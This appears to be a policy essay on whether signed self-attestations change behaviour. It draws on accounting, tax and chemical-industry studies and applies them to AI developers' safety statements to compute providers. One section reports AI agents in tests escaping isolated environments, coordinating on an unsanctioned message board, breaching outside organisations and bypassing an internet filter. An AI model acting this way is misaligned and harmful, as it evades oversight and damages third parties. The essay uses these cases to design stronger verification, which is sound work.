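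The evidence is thin, though. Only six exempt companies in the sample restated their accounts before the Act. If two more of them had replaced their chief executive, the replacement rate among exempt companies would have fallen slightly, from 50% before the Act to 47% after it, instead of rising. Pozner and colleagues also report that covered companies became 26% less likely to replace their chief executive in a regression that controls for media coverage, profitability and other factors, but the rate hardly changed in the raw counts.

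The timing is also a problem, because the "after" period begins in July 2002, but companies did not have to file section 404 reports until November 2004. Many of the covered companies could therefore have announced their restatements before any auditor had given an opinion on their controls. Pozner and colleagues reply, in effect, that the law conferred legitimacy as soon as Congress enacted it. If so, the protection came from the companies' legal status, not from an auditor's findings.

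Another explanation they mention is that investors may have suspected exempt companies of manipulating their public float to stay below the threshold and avoid scrutiny. Those companies' boards would then have been under more pressure to act. In an earlier study of a broader set of companies, they found that Sarbanes-Oxley made boards more likely to replace the chief executive after a restatement. Any protective effect may therefore be limited to companies near the threshold.

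### Income that someone else also reports

Tax returns allow a better comparison, because the same return can contain both figures that an outsider has already reported and figures that rest only on the taxpayer's word. In Denmark, employers and banks tell the tax authority what wages and interest they have paid, but there may be no such record of a self-employed carpenter's earnings from private customers.

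In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) randomly chose half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers for thorough audits and left the rest unaudited. The audits showed that evasion was close to zero for income that third parties had reported and substantial for income that taxpayers reported themselves. An earlier version of the paper put the evasion rates at 0.3% and 37%, and the share of all income reported by third parties at 95%.

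These figures suggest that Danes pay their taxes largely because they have little opportunity to cheat. At those rates, people would conceal roughly 2% of all income, and nearly nine-tenths of the concealed income would come from the 5% that nobody else reports. If third parties reported only half of all income and the two rates stayed the same, people would conceal about 19% of the total.

The sample avoids the selection problem in the restatement studies because the researchers chose whom to audit at random, not from returns already proved false. But they did not randomize which income third parties would report. People who choose self-employment may be more willing to cheat than those who choose a salaried job, so making the carpenter's customers report their payments might not bring evasion down to 0.3%. The audits also missed some evasion, because an auditor may find no trace of wages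 that an employer pays in cash and neither side reports. A third party's report is useful only if the third party has no reason to help hide the income.

The next year, the researchers tested the effect of threatening an audit. The tax authority sent warning letters to randomly selected people, some of whom it had audited the year before. Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to declare more self-reported income, but not more of the income that third parties reported. The letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher probability of an audit.

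The letters show that a threat can change what people report before anyone checks. Taxpayers who declare more income after a warning probably already knew about at least some of the extra income, although a few may have just added up their receipts more carefully.

### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

Companies also make voluntary commitments, and a false statement about these may carry no legal penalty. The US chemical industry's trade association created a program of such commitments, Responsible Care, in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which included more than 100 management practices.

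According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify them. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so for that reason. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Responsible Care is therefore a good example of how a named signatory behaves when there is almost no liability or verification.

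The codes also required members to keep reducing waste and pollution without specifying by how much. A company could have met this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of the same size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit:

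relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for that size and branch

King and Lenox counted a company as improving if its facilities' relative emissions fell from one year to the next. Members of Responsible Care started out dirtier than comparable companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so members did get cleaner. But they improved no faster after the program began than before it, while non-members began improving faster. King and Lenox suggest that environmental groups and other outsiders may have turned their attention to companies that had not joined.

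When King and Lenox used a stricter method that compares each company with itself before and after joining or leaving, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Most members had joined at the start, so there were few changes in membership to analyze. They conclude that there is good reason to doubt the program helped, but urge caution about saying it did harm.

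Gamper-Rabindran and Finger returned to the question in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies could have joined the program because of how much they expected to pollute, so the study used the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. For example, pressure from local regulators on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make Dow more likely to join, but it should not directly affect pollution at Dow's plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant gets cleaner anyway, the program may be the cause.

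The analysis found no reduction in members' pollution per employee on average. In several versions, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% compared with similar plants, more than the 6% by which the average plant reduced it each year.

Without corrections for other differences between the plants, the program would have looked like a success, because from 1990 to 2000 members cut this kind of pollution by 11.8% a year and non-members by only 2.6%. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's conclusion therefore depends on their having accounted for those differences properly. Their method also assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper for the company to clean up its others. If Dow's engineers can apply what they learned in New Jersey to a plant in Louisiana, the method may wrongly attribute the resulting reductions to the program.

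The two studies show that a chief executive's signature on a progress report is poor evidence of lower pollution, but neither shows that the signed self-assessments were false. A company could have adopted all the management practices, reported this truthfully, and emitted as much as before. The emissions data also come from the facilities' own reports, and King and Lenox note that members may have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully.

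King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear plants regulate themselves. The institute twice gave its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the Commission ordered a plant to shut down. The institute had fewer companies to watch, and they competed less with each other, so the threat of government action may not be the only reason it had more success. But Short and Toffel's research on the Clean Air Act also suggests that government oversight matters, since facilities followed through on their promises more often when regulators were watching closely.

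King and Lenox propose that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to administer penalties. An outsider has less reason to be lenient than an association whose board consists of its members' executives, but must know enough to recognize a false claim. The auditors in Rice and Weber's study had access to the companies' records and staff, but some of them earned extra fees from the companies they were judging. The chemical association eventually moved toward outside checks, but its members had no third-party certification until 2002, after the period that both studies covered.

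### Checking everyone, checking some, and threatening to check

Checking everyone worked far better for Danish wages than for companies' internal controls. Employers have to calculate wages anyway, so the tax authority can easily compare two figures for the same payment. No outsider routinely records whether a company's controls work, so an auditor has to examine them, which is slow and requires judgment.

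Where no such second record exists, a thorough check of a few companies may deter as many false statements as a light check of all of them. The company in the earlier example saves $1 million by not complying and pays $5 million if someone proves its statement false, so it cheats unless the chance of detection is at least 20%. Suppose a light check exposes 30% of false statements and a thorough one exposes 90%. The 30% is roughly the share of restating companies in Rice and Weber's study that had reported their weaknesses. Thoroughly checking a third of companies, chosen at random, would then give each company the same 30% chance of detection as lightly checking all of them.

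| Check | Companies checked | Overall chance of detection | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light check of every company | 100% | 30% | $1.50m |
| Light check of a random quarter | 25% | 7.5% | $0.38m |
| Thorough check of a random quarter | 25% | 22.5% | $1.13m |

Checking every company lightly and checking a quarter of them thoroughly both make cheating unprofitable. If a thorough check costs three times as much as a light one, the second option costs 25% less in total and spares three-quarters of the small companies the expense in any given year. Checking a quarter of companies lightly is cheapest, but it deters this company no more than a much smaller penalty would.

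Companies must not know in advance whether they have been randomly chosen for inspection. If a company knows in March that inspectors will come in June, it can comply only for the visit, or stage evidence, as prosecutors say the defendants did in the Super Micro case. Companies that know they won't be checked that year can ignore the threat of inspection.

A threat alone costs even less, but it works only if people believe it. The evidence on whether threats improve compliance is mixed. The Danish letters raised reported income, but announcing more audits did not improve compliance in Telle's small Norwegian experiment. However, the Danish authority wrote to individuals about their own tax returns, and they could respond simply by reporting more income. A factory may have to buy equipment or change how it operates, so its managers have more reason to wait and see whether the inspectors come.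 If a regulator sent warnings every year but seldom audited anyone, people would probably learn to ignore them.

Deterrence also works only on people who know that their statement is false, or who suspect it enough to investigate. A small company with too few accountants may sincerely report that its controls are effective when they are not. If 1,000 companies have weaknesses they don't know about, the light check of every company would find 300 of them, and the thorough check of a random quarter would find 225. The prospect of an audit might persuade some of these companies to hire an expert to look for problems first, but those confident in their controls would have no reason to pay for that.

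## What would make a developer's attestation to a compute provider change behavior

A compute provider is in a better position than most recipients of self-attestations because it can see how many chips a developer is using and can switch them off during a training run, which may last months. A federal agency that received a software supplier's form could do neither. But safety attestations mostly concern things the provider can't see, such as whether the developer tested a model properly before training a larger one.

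### What researchers have proposed

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government require providers to run the kind of identity checks that banks run on their clients, but only for customers using enough computing power to train a frontier model. Most of the information collected would concern identity, such as who owns and directs the company. If the government made the AI companies' 2023 voluntary commitments mandatory, providers could also have to ask customers for something close to a safety attestation, confirming that they follow safe-development practices, including cybersecurity standards.

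*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for a compute provider. It can secure models against theft, keep records of how customers use its chips, verify customers' statements about that use, and enforce rules by restricting access. For example, a developer training one large model that must be reported to the government might claim to be training several small ones. The provider would compare this claim with its own data and flag any inconsistency. Providers could also put safety conditions in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

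Part of that comparison is simple arithmetic. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula, in which utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it actually achieves:

operations = peak operations per second × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose a developer uses 50,000 chips for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 threshold at which President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report a training run. A developer that claimed to have used a tenth of this total would be easy to catch.

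The total compute a developer uses doesn't show what it did with the chips. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from inference (running a finished model). But without looking at a developer's code or data, a provider can't currently tell whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

More recent proposals go further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers collect confirmation that large customers comply with safety regulations, and let regulators inspect the records. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting access to the latest chips to members of a regulatory scheme, who would notify the government before a frontier training run and share their safety test results. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics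 consider identity checks at cloud providers incompatible with privacy rules.

The US government took a few steps in this direction and then stopped. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report any that were training large models, along with the computing power they expected to use. President Trump told officials in January 2025 to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). In June 2026 he signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary.

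### What providers ask for now

No compute provider appears to require a safety attestation before a training run, but providers do ask for more general assurances. The terms of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, require customers of one service to warrant that their data and its use will not break any law. A developer could keep to this self-attestation while training a dangerous model, because training one may be legal.

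The terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, require customers to provide information about their content when AWS reasonably requests it to verify compliance. AWS could use this right to request safety records if its terms contained a safety condition for training. Its responsible AI policy (AWS, 2025) instead prohibits certain uses of its AI services, such as intentional disinformation. None of the exhibits listed in CoreWeave's contract with Meta has a title that suggests a statement about model safety. They cover matters such as security, privacy, acceptable use and maintenance.

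CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI makes OpenAI solely responsible for the environment it runs on the rented machines. CoreWeave may not access OpenAI's data there unless the law requires it, and has no right to examine that data to see whether any legal requirements apply to it. A provider with a contract like this would probably have to renegotiate before it could check a safety attestation.

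The argument for requiring one depends on five premises:

1. A false statement would break a law or a contract.
2. The falsehood would probably come to light.
3. The claim is precise enough to be false, and the signer can know whether it is.
4. The provider would act on a false statement.
5. The signer would have something to lose.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 17%. But they are linked, and a law that punished providers for ignoring false statements could make several of them more likely to be true at once.

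### Whether a false statement would be unlawful

The criminal statute used against Nitin Shah covers matters within the federal government's jurisdiction, and a private training run on rented chips normally isn't one. A law could change this by requiring providers to collect the statements for a regulator, since a lie to the provider could then mislead the government. The False Claims Act is even less likely to apply, because a developer pays the provider with its own money. It might apply if the developer was training the model under a federal contract and the statement affected payment.

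Federal wire fraud law is more promising. It sets a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison for using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by lying. A developer might argue that it paid in full and the provider lost nothing. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), where a painting contractor had won public work by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Court held that obtaining a contract through a material lie can be fraud even if the liar did not intend to cause economic loss.

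Prosecutors would still have to show that computing time counts as property, that the signer knew the statement was false, and that the developer used the false statement to obtain the computing time. The last requirement may not be met if a contract already entitles the developer to the chips, because a lie partway through the contract may gain it nothing new. The provider could avoid this problem by requiring a new statement before it releases each batch of chips.

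If a developer warrants in a contract that a statement is true, it breaches the contract when the statement is false, even if the signer believed it, so the provider doesn't have to prove what the signer knew. But contract damages compensate the provider for its loss, and a provider that has been paid on time may have lost almost nothing. Most of the people an unsafe model could harm are not parties to the contract and usually can't sue under it.

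The two companies can partly solve this by agreeing on the consequences in advance. A right to suspend service is simpler than a fixed payment, because courts may refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the likely loss.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, may already cover false statements to a compute provider. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. The ban is not limited to statements made to the state, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

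New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In September 2026, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding", but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

| | False statements | Whistleblowers | Maximum penalty |
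|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents; offers no reward | $1m per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500m |
| RAISE Act | Lets the attorney general sue large developers | Leaves protection to general labor law | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
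| White House accord | No legal penalty | No enforceable protection | None |

### Whether the falsehood would come to light

A developer's staff are most likely to know that a statement is false, as contractors' staff were in the defense cases. SB 53 protects some of them if they report violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. An engineer who told a compute provider that a statement was false could not rely on this protection, because providers are not on that list. The engineer also could not expect a share of any fine, unlike the whistleblowers who sued defense contractors.

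*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers whistleblower programs and staff interviews as ways for countries to check each other's AI development. Both are relatively simple and could start soon, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. A company has less power over its employees than a state does, so these methods may work better on developers than on governments.

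The chance that someone reports a false attestation depends heavily on how many people know it is false. Suppose each of them independently has a 3% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 14% if five people know and 60% if 30 know. A provider should therefore prefer claims about work that involves many people, and ask several of them for sub-certifications. The real figures would be lower if colleagues influence each other to stay silent.

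Incidents can also reveal a false statement, although usually after the harm has occurred. From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with many steps) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, that its agents had probably carried it out. If OpenAI had told a provider that its agents were isolated, the first sign that this was false would have come from Hugging Face.

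Usage data can reveal a developer's false claims about how much computing power it uses, as long as the developer uses only one provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer turned away by one provider can divide its work among several, each of which would see only its own share. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers share information to prevent this.

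Compute providers could violate antitrust law by sharing customer data, but a cryptographic method called private set intersection may limit what they learn. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggests using it so that providers learn only when a customer near the threshold is also using large amounts of computing power elsewhere.

Verifying claims about safety tests requires someone with access to the developer's records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists compliance with safety evaluation protocols among the things that could be verified now or soon, and suggests human audits as one method. This is compatible with Heim and colleagues' more cautious view, because an auditor could examine records that the provider may not see. Eventually, secure hardware might let a developer prove that it ran a test without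 revealing its code, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated this for practical use.

### Whether the signer can know the truth

Safety claims are often too vague to disprove. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a frontier AI rule can be enforced only if its terms are clearly defined. It compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 cyber incident reporting law, which still lacked a settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

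Even a precise claim can be false without the signer knowing. "Our test environment is isolated from the internet" is fairly precise, and two leading developers could probably have signed it sincerely in June 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

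On July 30, Anthropic disclosed similar failures in its own tests. Three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

A penalty for lying would probably not have prevented these failures. If an executive had signed a statement of isolation in June and been honestly mistaken, wire fraud law would not have applied, and SB 53 would have excused the mistake if it was reasonable. The statement could have helped only by making somebody test the isolation before signing. Developers would be more likely to run that test if they had to report how many times testers tried to get out of the environment and how often they succeeded, rather than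 whether the environment is isolated.

The excuse also weakens after the first failure. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An executive who had signed a statement of isolation earlier that month without new tests would have had trouble calling the statement reasonable, because the July attack had already given the company a reason to doubt its controls.

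Promises pose a different problem, because a company can change its mind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks from its models, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped this pledge in a new version on February 24, 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

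Suppose an Anthropic executive had told a provider in January that the company would pause in those circumstances. Under the rule in Shah's case, the February revision would not have made that statement false unless the executive intended to break the promise when making it. A statement that the current policy required a pause would have been true in January but would not have covered March.

A provider that wants to rely on a developer's commitment needs it in the contract, where the developer can't change it without the provider's agreement. SB 53 gives less protection. It allows fines for large developers that don't follow their published safety frameworks, but these developers may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

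### Whether the provider would act

Heim and Egan note that a provider can restrict or shut off access to its chips at any stage. It may have strong reasons not to. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at up to about $22.4 billion, which would be around $12 million a day if spread evenly over five years. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and develop competing models. A provider in that position might overlook a false statement to protect its investment, or use a minor error as an excuse to delay a competitor's training run.

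Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement when a verification tool can also be used to enforce rules. Under a developer's contract with a compute provider, an independent auditor could decide whether the developer's statement was false. If the auditor found it false, the provider would have to suspend service, with no discretion to be lenient or harsh.

The prospect of punishment can change how an intermediary, such as a bank, behaves. According to Egan and Heim, from 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report certain transactions, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive, for example by splitting large transactions into smaller ones.

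Chip sellers seem to respond to legal risk too. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia has started requiring its partners to provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients, and to join its chip-tracking system if they want to remain official partners. It is unclear whether Nvidia had already planned these conditions. The November 2026 export rule increases that risk, because silence from a data center can now count as knowledge. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give companies the information they now need. Providers that renegotiate contracts for this reason could ask for safety information at the same time.

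CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI already lets it suspend service for as long as necessary to comply with a legally binding demand from an agency that oversees CoreWeave. If the suspension is solely the result of OpenAI breaching the contract, OpenAI still has to pay. If the contract also made false safety statements a breach, a law that let a regulator order suspensions over them would therefore remove much of CoreWeave's financial reason to ignore them.

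Some developers, such as Google and Meta, can train models in their own data centers and would have no outside provider to answer to. A statement from one division to another would be worth little. Heim and colleagues argue that rules should also cover these companies' use of their own data centers, but a government agency would have to receive the statements.

Other developers could switch to a provider that asks for less. Switching is harder for the largest training runs because few companies have enough chips available, but Heim and Egan warn that customers might move to less regulated countries. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes Alexander's objection that highly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through computing power partly obsolete. An attestation before training can still affect how a developer builds such a model, but not what others do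 with it after release.

### Whether the signer has enough to lose

SB 53's maximum fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a large training run. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a day for a cluster of chips, and testing the cluster's isolation would leave the chips idle for two weeks. By skipping the tests and signing a false statement, the developer saves $140 million. This table compares possible consequences if there is a 30% chance that the falsehood comes to light and the provider acts:

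| Consequence | Cost to the developer | Expected cost | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m fine | $1m | $0.3m | No chance is high enough |
| 30-day suspension with payments continuing | $300m | $90m | 47% |
| 60-day suspension with payments continuing | $600m | $180m | 23% |

Only the 60-day suspension makes lying unprofitable. The table leaves out harm to the developer's reputation and the disadvantage of falling behind competitors, which could make even a short suspension a serious penalty. Honesty could also cost the developer less if it did most of the tests before it started paying for the full cluster.

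A long suspension is less of a threat if nobody believes the provider would impose it. The developer may have millions of customers and a government contract that depend on the model, and the provider might be reluctant to interrupt its largest customer's work over a mistake in a form. The threat would be more believable if the length of the suspension depended on how serious the falsehood was. An honest error might stop the run only until the developer fixed the problem, while a deliberate lie could lead to the full 60-day suspension.

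If the statement is false, the executive who signs it may lose much less than the company. SB 53's fines fall on the developer, and a suspension affects all its shareholders. The company could agree in advance to withhold the signer's bonus if the statement turns out to be false, much as Sarbanes-Oxley requires some executives to repay bonuses after certain restatements. Exempting errors that the executive reports promptly would make the penalty less likely to discourage corrections.

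An attestation's effect also depends on which company signs it. CoreWeave's contract names OpenAI OpCo, LLC, one company in a larger group, as the customer. If a subsidiary with few assets signed, a fine or damages might have little effect, so a provider should ask the parent company to guarantee the attestation.

### A specimen statement

Published safety frameworks contain many assurances that would make poor attestations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's promise to "ensure rigorous security protocols are in place" when a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment. The evaluation gave the framework 0% for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient. Turned into an attestation, the promise might read:

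> We have rigorous security protocols in place for our frontier models.

The following, more precise version is for an invented developer, Example AI, which is about to train a model on chips rented from Example Cloud:

> **Statement to Example Cloud, March 1, 2027**
>
> From February 8 to 19, 2027, our security team made 200 attempts to reach the internet from the environment in which we will train and test Model 7. Configuration file E-31 describes this environment. Four attempts succeeded. We closed the routes they used, and on February 24 and 25 the team repeated all 200 attempts. None succeeded.
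>
> We know of one exception: two maintenance accounts can still connect to outside addresses. We will disable both before training starts on March 15.
>
> I have read the test report and the signed statements from our heads of infrastructure and security. We will keep these documents and the network logs for five years, and will show them to an independent auditor within five days of a request. Example Cloud may request an audit at any time.
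>
> We will notify Example Cloud within 24 hours if we learn that anything in this statement was untrue when I signed it, or is no longer true.
>
> If the auditor finds that this statement is false or that we have broken a promise in it, Example Cloud will suspend our access until the auditor confirms that we have corrected the problem. If we acted knowingly or recklessly, the suspension will last at least 60 days. We will continue to pay during any suspension.
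>
> Signed by Maria Lopez, chief technology officer, for Example AI and its parent company

Each change addresses a weakness in the original:

| Change | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Dates and a named configuration file | The company could claim later that it meant a different system |
| Number of attempts and successes | Nobody can disprove "rigorous", and an executive can sign without anyone running a test |
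| A listed exception | An honest company with a known gap would have to refuse or lie |
| A named signatory who has read specific documents | It would be hard to show what the company's leaders knew |
| Retained records and audits on request | The provider can't see the tests, so a false claim might never come to light |
| A duty to report errors and changes | A sincere statement may turn out to be false, or become outdated |
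| Suspension decided by an auditor | The provider may be too lenient as an investor or too harsh as a rival |
| Continued payment during a suspension | The provider would lose revenue by acting, and ordinary damages might be small |
| The parent company's signature | The subsidiary that signs might have few assets |

Some weaknesses remain. Example AI's own security team ran the tests and might have avoided the hardest attacks. The auditor could detect this by repeating a random sample of the attempts and adding some new ones. A court might also object to the continued payments as a penalty, although they would roughly match the revenue Example Cloud loses while it keeps the chips reserved.

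The more serious problem is that the statement could be true and the model could still get out. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% per attempt, at 95% confidence. OpenAI's July evaluation involved about 1,200 agents. If that many agents each tried once, we would expect around 18 to succeed at that rate. The agents might also be better than the security team at finding a way out.

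Example Cloud could reduce this risk by releasing the chips in stages and asking for new tests and a new statement before each stage. The security team could then use the partly trained model to look for ways out. A false statement at any stage would also be easier to treat as fraud, because Example AI would have used it to obtain more chips.
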